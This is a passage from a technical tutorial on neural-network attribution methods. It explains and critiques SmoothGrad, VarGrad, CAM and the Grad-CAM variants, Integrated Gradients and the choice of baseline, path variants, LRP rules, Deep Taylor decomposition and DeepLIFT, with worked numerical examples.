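|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.36 |

Both features run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so a noise level of 0.2 is the top of the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. At that level, SmoothGrad barely helps with saturation. As the noise grows further, the share of copies that land where the function slopes approaches half, whatever the original input was. The attribution therefore approaches 0.5 for any input, and it matches the Shapley value here only by coincidence.

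Noise can also push pixel values outside their valid range. About half the noisy copies of a black pixel, for example, fall below the minimum. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these out-of-range samples as a separate source of noise and estimates their share at about 12.6% in almost every SmoothGrad map. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which perturbs both.

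VarGrad, as defined in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of the slopes instead of their mean. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) describes its maps as particularly sparse. In the running example with noise of 0.5, VarGrad gives each feature about 0.07. For the linear function (x1 + x2)/2, the slopes are always 0.5, so VarGrad gives both features 0 although together they produce the entire score. This fits a theoretical result, cited in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives. VarGrad highlights the features whose influence changes near the input, which need not be the features with the most influence.

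### Class activation maps

Another way to avoid the speckle is to stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, before it reaches the pixels. This layer still has a spatial layout. Each of its filters produces a feature map, a small grid of activations that shows how strongly the filter responded at each place in the image.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks with a particularly simple ending. Such a network averages each feature map into one number, a step called global average pooling, and the score is a weighted sum of these averages. Write A^k_ij for the activation of feature map k at position (i, j), Z for the number of positions and wk for the weight of map k. Leaving out a constant bias, the score is

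f = Σk wk · (1/Z) Σij A^k_ij = (1/Z) Σij [ Σk wk A^k_ij ].

The bracket on the right contains one number per position, and these numbers form the CAM heatmap. Their average equals the score exactly because everything after the last convolutional layer is linear.

Networks that end differently have to be modified. Zhou and colleagues removed the final fully connected layers (in which every output depends on every input) from several networks, added average pooling and trained them further. For VGG, a standard image network, the share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. A user who makes this change also explains the new network instead of the original one.

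### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights that CAM reads from the network with gradients, so that the network can stay as it is. The method has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and store the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16 there are 512 of them, each with 14 by 14 positions.
2. Send the gradient of the class score back to this layer, which gives a slope ∂f/∂A^k_ij for every activation.
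3. Average the slopes within each feature map to get its weight, αk = (1/Z) Σij ∂f/∂A^k_ij.
4. Add up the weighted maps and replace negative values with zero: L = ReLU(Σk αk A^k).
5. Enlarge L to the size of the image by interpolation and lay it over the photograph as a heatmap.

In a network that suits CAM, the slope ∂f/∂A^k_ij is wk/Z at every position, so the average slope αk is also wk/Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by Z, and scaling the heatmap removes this factor. In this sense Grad-CAM generalises CAM. In other networks the slopes vary with position, and a single average cannot represent them all.

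The ReLU in the fourth step removes places that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that these places probably belong to other classes, and without the ReLU the error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But with the ReLU, the map cannot show evidence against a class, which LIME and KernelSHAP both report as negative numbers.

Saturation also affects Grad-CAM. If x1 and x2 in the running example were activations in the last convolutional layer, their slopes would be 0, so both weights would be 0 and the map would be blank. Sarpong and Commey list variants that avoid this by measuring the weights. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and takes the resulting score, and Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time. Each method needs hundreds of forward passes for a layer the size of VGG-16's.

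### The original human studies

Pixel-level gradient maps for "cat" and "dog" often look almost the same on a photograph that contains both animals. To test whether Grad-CAM separates classes better, Selvaraju and colleagues showed visualisations to 43 online workers. Each image contained objects of exactly two categories, and the workers had to choose which one the visualisation depicted, so guessing would be right about half the time. They were right in 44.44% of cases with guided back-propagation, a modified gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass. They were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided back-propagation visualisation by the Grad-CAM map.

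In a second study, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet on images that both networks had classified correctly. Using only the visualisations, they rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.00 with guided back-propagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, so most of the preference for VGG-16 was present without Grad-CAM. Both studies tested Guided Grad-CAM rather than the plain heatmap that people usually mean by "Grad-CAM", and neither included LIME.

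Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps for 2,510 photographs with occlusion maps, which measure the effect of covering parts of the image. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided back-propagation, so Grad-CAM agreed more closely with the occlusion maps, but the agreement was weak.

In one demonstration, they altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999, while the probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10^−20. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, which they present as robustness to such attacks. But the map is scaled to its own maximum and explains the logit, so it can look convincing even for a class with almost zero probability. It also doesn't show why the prediction changed.

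### Resolution and the choice of layer

A grid of 14 by 14 positions over an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives one number for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Interpolation makes the heatmap look smooth but adds no detail. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this low resolution is why thin bicycles were missing from some of their maps. GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer is even coarser, with only 7 by 7 positions, and Zhou and colleagues removed layers from the network to get 14 by 14. The modified network's error in placing boxes was 43.0% instead of 49.3%, but it classified images slightly worse.

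Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got steadily worse in earlier layers, whose filters respond to local patterns such as edges rather than to parts of objects. Two Grad-CAM maps of the same prediction can therefore differ because they were computed at different layers. LayerCAM, another variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, combines maps from several layers to get more detail.

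An activation in a late layer also depends on pixels from a much larger area of the photograph than the block it covers in the heatmap, so a bright patch marks the centre of that area but doesn't show how far the area extends.

### Grad-CAM++

Averaging over all positions favours feature maps that are active over a large area. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with three feature maps of 80 positions each, which respond to separate parts of the evidence and are active at 15, 4 and 2 positions. If the activation and the slope are both 1 at the active positions and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest part is almost invisible in the heatmap, which is a problem when a photograph contains several dogs of different sizes.

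Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive slopes:

wk = Σij α^k_ij · ReLU(∂Y/∂A^k_ij),

α^k_ij = (∂²Y/(∂A^k_ij)²) / [ 2 ∂²Y/(∂A^k_ij)² + Σab A^k_ab · ∂³Y/(∂A^k_ij)³ ].

The sum over a and b includes all positions in feature map k. Y is the exponential of the class score f, because the formula uses second and third derivatives, which are zero for a ReLU network's score. As in Grad-CAM, the heatmap is ReLU(Σk wk A^k). Sarpong and Commey's survey omits the factor ReLU(∂Y/∂A^k_ij) from the weight, so code based on that formula will produce different maps.

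The derivatives look expensive, but for a ReLU network they reduce to powers of the ordinary slope s = ∂f/∂A^k_ij. Wherever s is not zero, the fraction simplifies to

α^k_ij = 1 / (2 + s · Σab A^k_ab).

One backward pass is therefore enough. In the example with three feature maps, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4 (about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50), apart from a common factor that scaling removes. The largest weight is now less than twice the smallest, compared with 7.5 times under Grad-CAM.

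Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked 13 people with no knowledge of the field to choose the map that best described the object in each of 250 photographs. Grad-CAM++ received 44% of the votes and Grad-CAM 22%, and the rest went to "same". The votes measure how well a map covers the object, but the network may have used only part of it.

They also multiplied each photograph by its heatmap and passed the result to VGG-16. On ImageNet, the network's confidence fell by an average of 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, but a map that covers more of the object also leaves more of the photograph visible, which can itself limit the fall. On Pascal VOC 2007, the average fall was again smaller with Grad-CAM++, but confidence increased for 21.4% of images with Grad-CAM and 19.0% with Grad-CAM++.

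### HiResCAM and places the network did not use

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both give each feature map a single weight. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that using a single weight can highlight places that had no effect on the score. Suppose a network has one feature map with two positions, left and right, and an activation of 4 at each. The final layer multiplies the left activation by 2 and the right one by 0, so the score is 8 and comes entirely from the left. Grad-CAM averages the slopes, 2 and 0, to get a weight of 1. It multiplies both activations by this weight and so highlights left and right equally.

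HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own slope:

Hij = Σk (∂f/∂A^k_ij) · A^k_ij.

In the example, HiResCAM gives 8 on the left and 0 on the right. It is gradient times input, applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If only one fully connected layer follows, the rest of the network is linear and the values add up to the score minus its bias. Draelos and Carin prove that in this case HiResCAM highlights only positions that raised the score. This guarantee applies to positions in the feature maps, each of which depends on a wide area of the photograph.

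How much this matters depends on the network's final layers. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets use global average pooling and one fully connected layer, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin therefore had to use modified versions of ResNet and DenseNet to compare the methods. For networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee. The critique therefore applies most strongly to networks with one fully connected layer and no average pooling. In Grad-CAM maps of chest scans, one such network appeared to use the heart and the body wall to detect lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

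Draelos and Carin also report a numerical comparison in which HiResCAM's error is 0 for every class. This adds nothing to the proof, because for these networks the correct answer is the HiResCAM map by definition. Their survey of human judgements is more informative. Online workers compared pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class, with five workers per pair. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object, although it was less faithful to the network. For dogs, workers judged Grad-CAM more focused in 53% of answers and HiResCAM in 26%.

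## Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients (IG), introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. The attributions therefore depend on the baseline and on the inputs along the path.

### The path and the integral

IG moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line. At a fraction α of the way, the network receives x′ + α(x − x′). If the baseline is black, these intermediate inputs are darkened copies of the photograph. The attribution of feature i is

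ai = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the factor in front of it is the change in that feature from the baseline to the input.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Write g(α) for the score at fraction α. As α grows, each feature changes at the rate xi − x′i, and the score responds according to that feature's slope:

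g′(α) = Σ (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left and, term by term, a1 + … + an on the right.

In the running example, the line runs through the points (α, α), where the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α). The slope with respect to each feature is 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards. The average slope is 0.5 and each feature changes by 1, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5), the same as the Shapley values.

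For a real network, a program replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points, α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. With five points, each feature in the running example gets 0.4, so the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′) and adding points if the two are not close. Errors in single features can cancel out in the sum, so this check can miss them.

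Completeness also lets a user add up attributions by group. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues had found no experiment that could separate a bad explanation from a badly behaved model, so they argued for IG from axioms:

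- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. A second part is the Shapley value's null-player axiom, which gives unused features zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Linearity, as for Shapley values: sums of models get sums of attributions.
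- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the score, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

IG satisfies all four. If only one feature changes, the factor xi − x′i is zero for every other feature, so by completeness that feature receives the entire difference in output. The slopes depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, and the same holds for integrals, which gives linearity. If two features have equal values at the baseline and at the input, they stay equal along the straight line between those points, so a function that is symmetric in the two features has the same slope for both at every point on the line.

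These arguments require the gradient to exist. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the original conditions for completeness were too weak. They prove completeness for Lipschitz functions (those with bounded steepness), which include ReLU networks, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. The function max(x1, x2) fails this condition on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because x1 = x2 along the whole path and the gradient does not exist at such points.

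Software still returns an answer. Suppose a network computes the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, and the software takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0. The attributions are then (0, 1). If the network computes the same function as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1, they are (1, 0). The software's output therefore violates both symmetry and implementation invariance.

### What the uniqueness theorems show

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the axioms lead to IG alone. Path methods may take any route from the baseline to the input, and they credit each feature with its slope times its movement along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the second part of sensitivity, and that IG is the only symmetric path method.

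The first claim came from a theorem in economics about sharing the cost of a project, where more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that the claim fails for neural networks, whose scores can fall as well as rise. They repair it by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative attribution if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the score. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are averages over paths on which no feature moves back towards its baseline value. These include IG and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline, which averages over all paths that switch features one at a time.

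Lerma and Lucas disproved the second claim. Symmetry restricts the path only for features that have the same starting and final values, so a method can use curved paths in all other cases. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to prefer it to the straight line.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves new uniqueness theorems for IG using additional axioms. One of these axioms, affine scale invariance, requires that attributions stay the same after a change of units, such as converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius in the input, the baseline and the model. Among methods that use a single path along which no feature reverses direction, only IG satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

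Another theorem also covers methods that average over paths, but it needs an axiom called proportionality. Under this axiom, attributions must be proportional to the features' values if the score depends only on the features' sum and the baseline is zero. The running example meets these conditions. At the input (3, 1), IG gives 0.75 and 0.25, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each because either feature alone is enough for the full score. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for investors sharing a profit than for features of a model.

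A third theorem starts from products of powers. For x1^100 · x2 with a zero baseline, IG gives x1 a share of 100/101, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature half. In each theorem, the extra axiom is a preference about how to divide credit, and someone with a different preference can reasonably choose another method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best method exists.

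Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG assigns the whole score to x1, which is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. IG's answer can also change abruptly, since moving the input from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1) shifts the whole score from x1 to x2. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLUs, while a model whose gradient changes gradually limits how fast the attributions can change.

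### What the baseline decides

None of these theorems selects a baseline, and the attributions can depend on which one is used. For f = x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1), the path from the baseline (0, 0) runs through the points (α, α). The slope for each feature equals the value of the other, α, which averages 1/2 along the path, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2). From the baseline (1, 0), x1 doesn't change and gets 0, while the slope for x2 is 1 throughout, so the attributions are (0, 1).

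Both results are complete, and both baselines have a score of 0, so we cannot choose between them by checking that the baseline's score is near zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise. They also ask that the baseline contain no signal, because an image with a tiny, carefully designed alteration can have a zero score for "elephant" and still introduce artifacts into the attributions. Whether x1 = 0 or x1 = 1 means "no signal" depends on what x1 represents.

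*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a user leaves the baseline at zero and a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, the factor xi − x′i is 0, so IG gives blood sugar an attribution of zero.

When the baseline is black, integrated gradients gives black pixels no attribution, as gradient times input does. In one photograph, the black parts of a killer whale get none, although they are part of the animal. This weakens the defence that the baseline is supposed to represent what is absent and that absent features should get no credit. Any other single-colour baseline only moves the problem to pixels of that colour.

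For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero baseline, which is not the embedding of any real word. They justify it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) apply IG inside the layers of the language model BERT to measure how much each token contributes to another token's representation. They compared the contributions through a layer's separate parts with those through the whole layer. The baseline for the attention step, which mixes information between tokens, most affected how well the two agreed. The best settings used the receiving token's own embedding as the baseline for every token. This makes the token's contribution to itself zero by construction, as a black baseline does for black pixels, so Suzuki and colleagues had to estimate that contribution separately.

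### Blurred, random and averaged baselines

Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline avoids having to choose a colour. Sturmfels and colleagues note that this baseline favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. They also try the valid image furthest from the input, which differs from it at every pixel but contains a great deal of information about it. An image of random noise avoids both problems, but some of its pixels will happen to match the input and get almost no attribution.

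Averaging the attributions over many baselines reduces such accidents. Expected Gradients, by Erion and colleagues, uses training examples as baselines:

ai = E[ (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) ].

E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from the training data and fractions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each draw uses a new baseline and a new α, so it requires only one gradient. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average score of the baselines. For x1 · x2 at (1, 1), if half the baselines are (0, 0) and half are (1, 0), the attributions are (1/4, 3/4).

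Averaging over baselines still leaves a blind spot. In a linear model, Expected Gradients gives feature i its weight times its difference from the training average, so a pixel of average brightness gets zero whatever its weight. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the method needs more gradient evaluations than IG to converge. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that it often gives too much importance to irrelevant background.

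Software libraries implement this procedure as GradientSHAP, and SHAP's GradientExplainer is a version of it. Some versions also add noise to the input, as SmoothGrad does. Despite the name, the results do not generally converge to Shapley values. In the running example at (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the only baseline and no added noise, they converge to IG's 0.75 and 0.25.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that the image classifier Inception V4 had classified correctly. They removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the logit fell. Baselines of training images and of uniform noise did better than most others, but they did not name a best baseline. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that such a test favours baselines that represent missing pixels the same way.

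### The input-shift objection

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, object that a harmless change in how inputs are encoded can change an explanation. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, adjusting its first-layer biases to compensate. The two networks have the same outputs and gradients for corresponding images, so their gradient maps were identical. However, their maps from gradient times input and from IG with an all-zero baseline differed.

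A one-pixel example shows why. If the first network's score is 2x and the pixel is 0.8, IG gives 1.6 with a baseline of 0. The second network's score is 2(x + 1) and its pixel is −0.2. IG gives −0.4 with a baseline of 0, because 0 encodes white in this network. It gives 1.6 again with a baseline of −1, which encodes black.

Kindermans and colleagues confirmed that the maps matched when both baselines were black. They then shifted the pixels by different amounts in a checkerboard pattern, and the maps differed for every IG baseline they tested. After this shift, a uniform image in the new encoding no longer corresponds to a uniform image in the old one.

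Affine scale invariance partly answers this objection. IG's attributions do not change when the same shift is applied to the input, the baseline and the network, even if that shift is a checkerboard. The maps differed because the baselines represented different images. The practical danger remains, since someone who is given a network and leaves the baseline at zero may not know which image zero represents. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, but warn that this does not guarantee reliable attributions under every transformation. Expected Gradients avoids the problem for constant shifts of either kind, because its baselines come from the training data and shift with it.

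### Other paths from the baseline to the input

The straight line passes mostly through off-distribution inputs. With a black baseline, these look like very dark photographs, and with a training image as the baseline, they look like double exposures. The network's gradients on such inputs can be erratic, and IG adds them all up. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the output of Inception V4 along the line and found that it rose at small values of α and then flattened, so the largest contributions came from images that were almost black.

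A different path changes the attributions wherever features interact. For x1 · x2, moving x1 from 0 to 1 and then x2 gives attributions of (0, 1), because x1 has no effect while x2 is still 0. In the running example, the same path gives (1, 0), because x1 alone produces the whole score.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) introduces Guided IG, which uses the network's gradients to choose the order in which features move from the baseline to the input. At each step it moves the features with the smallest gradients, so the least important parts of the image appear first and the path avoids regions where the score changes erratically. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that this preserves symmetry, but linearity no longer holds in general because the path for a sum of two models can differ from the paths for the individual models.

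Blur IG (Xu and colleagues, 2020) starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually removes the blur. It needs no baseline colour, but Kim, Lee and colleagues find that its maps tend to emphasise edges (*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, 2026).

Their own method, Spectral IG, also proceeds from coarse to fine. It treats each colour channel of the difference x − x′ as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is one column multiplied by one row, and its singular value measures its size. Large patterns, which usually capture the main shapes, enter the path before small ones, which contain fine texture and noise. An overlap setting controls how gradually each pattern enters. At the default of 0.4, the largest pattern enters between α = 0 and 0.4, and a pattern half as large enters between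 0.3 and 0.7. At an overlap of 1, the path is the same straight line that IG uses.

Spectral IG can violate symmetry, although Kim and colleagues present it as keeping all of IG's axiomatic guarantees. One example uses a black baseline and a two-by-two-pixel image with values 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The largest pattern alone has 1.17 and 0.72 in the top row, so the two top pixels follow different paths to the same value. If the score is the product of these two pixels, their attributions are about 0.28 and 0.72, whereas symmetry requires 0.5 each. The first pixel also rises above its final value before falling back to it, so the path leaves the range between baseline and input. Kim and colleagues prove a different kind of symmetry, which is that if rotating an image by 90 degrees or reflecting it never changes the score, the heatmap rotates or reflects along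 with the image.

The table compares the methods on ImageNet by their insertion result minus their deletion result, where higher is better. The insertion result measures the network's confidence as pixels are added to an image in order of attribution, and the deletion result measures it as they are removed in the same order.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 |
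| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The same networks gave less uniform results on photographs of pets and flowers. Spectral IG had the best score in four of these six cases, but with VGG16 on flowers it barely beat IG, at 0.322 against 0.318. Guided IG scored below IG in three of the six. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the path, because Blur IG starts from a blurred image, while the other methods in the table that use a baseline start from a black one.

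Kim and colleagues also retrained a network on small photographs after removing the highest-ranked pixels. When they removed half of the pixels, accuracy fell to about 30% with Spectral IG's ranking, lower than with any other method they tested. This result supports the ranking without relying on how a network responds to unfamiliar images. In a pilot study on text, however, Spectral IG came close to IG's results only with a large overlap, which makes the path nearly straight.

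## Passing the score back layer by layer: LRP and DeepLIFT

LRP and DeepLIFT need only one backward pass per explanation, whereas Integrated Gradients needs tens or hundreds of gradients. In that pass, LRP divides up the score one layer at a time, and DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the score and the baseline's score. The result depends on the rule for dividing a neuron's share among its inputs, and some popular rules produce nearly the same heatmap for every class.

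### How LRP divides the score

LRP starts at the output neuron, whose relevance is the score itself. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, and adds up the shares that a neuron receives from the layer above. Write xi for the activation of neuron i, wij for the weight from neuron i to neuron j, and bj for the bias of j. Neuron i contributes zij = xi · wij to neuron j, and the input to j's activation function is zj = Σi zij + bj. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

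Ri = Σj (zij / zj) · Rj.

Suppose three inputs with activations 2, 1 and 2 feed two ReLU neurons, A and B, which have no biases, and the score is A + B. A's weights are 3, 3 and −3, so the inputs contribute 6, 3 and −6, and A's output is 3. B's weights are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the inputs contribute 1, 0 and 1, and B's output is 2. The score is 5, of which A receives 3 as its relevance and B receives 2. Each neuron's relevance splits into the contributions above, so the three inputs get 7, 3 and −5, which add up to 5.

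Bach and colleagues define LRP by the requirement that this total be conserved. Many rules meet that requirement, so "LRP" refers to a family of methods.

The starting relevance can be the score of any class, including one the network did not predict. When Bach and colleagues explained the score for "6" on a handwritten 2, the lower part of the digit had positive relevance, but the arc at the top, which a 6 lacks, had strongly negative relevance. *What is relevant in a text document?* likewise divides each class's score separately among the parts of a text classifier's input.

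In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same attributions as gradient times input, so it also fails on the running example, f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1) the hidden unit's output is 0 and the score of 1 comes entirely from the output neuron's bias, so the bias absorbs all the relevance and both features get 0. Bach and colleagues mention that one can spread the bias's share over the neuron's inputs. Spreading it equally at both layers gives each feature 0.5, but it sends the whole score through a hidden unit that contributed nothing.

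### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, zj is close to zero and the ratio zij / zj becomes very large. The epsilon rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

Ri = Σj [ zij / (zj + ε · sign(zj)) ] · Rj.

The added ε absorbs part of the relevance, especially at neurons whose contributions cancel. A tiny ε only prevents division by zero, while a large one also suppresses weak or contradictory evidence. A tiny ε does not prevent very large ratios of output to input in sigmoid units, which output 0.5 when their input is 0. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, although the slope is only about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with these units.

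The gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before distributing the relevance, which favours supporting contributions over opposing ones. At γ = 0 it is the same as the basic rule. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the opposing contributions disappear as γ grows.

The alpha-beta rule treats the two signs separately. Write zij⁺ and zij⁻ for the sizes of the positive and negative contributions, and zj⁺ and zj⁻ for their totals, including the bias. Then

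Ri = Σj ( α · zij⁺ / zj⁺ − β · zij⁻ / zj⁻ ) · Rj, with α − β = 1.

Contributions of opposite sign can no longer cancel in a denominator, and the user decides how much opposing evidence counts. The special case α = 1 and β = 0, also called the z⁺ rule, ignores opposing evidence entirely. Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1, so a β of 1 in today's notation is −1 in theirs.

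The table shows how each rule divides the relevance of neuron A, which is 3.

| Rule | Input contributing 6 | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.5 | 2.25 | −4.5 | 2.25 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 (z⁺) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

### Why the rule changes with depth

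Practitioners usually combine rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) recommended a similar mixture, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the z⁺ rule in many of the convolutional layers.

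LRP's basic rule keeps negative relevance, which helps to distinguish one class from another, but over many layers it produces maps as noisy as the gradient. The z⁺ rule gives smooth maps that barely depend on the class. A mixture of rules therefore uses the basic or epsilon rule near the output, where the network combines evidence for each class, and a smoother rule in the many layers below.

LRP has no fixed criterion for choosing the exact mixture of rules. A 2019 overview of LRP, which Sixt and Landgraf quote, advises users to inspect the layers and ask people which kind of explanation they understand best. Two LRP maps of the same prediction can therefore differ simply because they were made with different rules, so a published map needs a list of the rules used at each layer.

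### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by intuition. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) derived some of them from a root point, which is an input similar to the real one but with a score of zero. For a detector of buildings, this could be the same photograph with the building blurred. A feature's relevance is then the slope of the score with respect to that feature at the root point, multiplied by the feature's value in the real input minus its value at the root point. A good root point for a whole network is hard to find, so Deep Taylor decomposition uses a separate one for each neuron.

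For neuron A, the inputs are (2, 1, 2) and the weights are (3, 3, −3). If the inputs come from ReLUs, they cannot be negative, so Montavon and colleagues shrink only those with positive weights, in proportion, until the neuron's output reaches zero at (4/3, 2/3, 2). The differences from the real input are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and multiplying them by the weights gives 2, 1 and 0, the same shares as under the z⁺ rule. If the inputs can take any value, the nearest root point gives shares proportional to the squared weights, so each input here gets 1. Another rule covers pixels, which have a minimum and a maximum value.

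Montavon and colleagues wanted heatmaps whose values add up to the network's score and are never negative. Ruling out negative values assumes that the model has no evidence against the class. They tested the rules on a small network that detected a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Most of the relevance fell on the correct digit, and the total matched the score. Using a single root point for the whole network lost much of the relevance.

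Sixt and Landgraf argue that the derivation breaks down in deeper networks. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions, so the calculation is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input, which the rules don't ensure. In an untrained three-layer network, every rule they tested placed some root points outside the input's region.

They also prove that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to a layer's input, the explanation is a form of gradient times input. If the root points may move, a suitable choice of them can justify any explanation. These results remove the theoretical argument for trusting the rules, but they don't show that a particular heatmap is wrong.

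### DeepLIFT and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT runs the network on the input being explained and on a reference input, or baseline, and records the difference Δ in each neuron's activation. Biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel and receive no share of the score.

Shrikumar and colleagues define the multiplier from a neuron x to a later neuron t as the contribution of x to Δt, divided by Δx. It is like a slope measured over a finite change instead of a tiny one. Multipliers obey a chain rule, so DeepLIFT multiplies them along each path through the network and adds the products, as in ordinary back-propagation. DeepLIFT therefore passes back multipliers, not relevances, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains. A feature's attribution is its multiplier times its difference from the reference.

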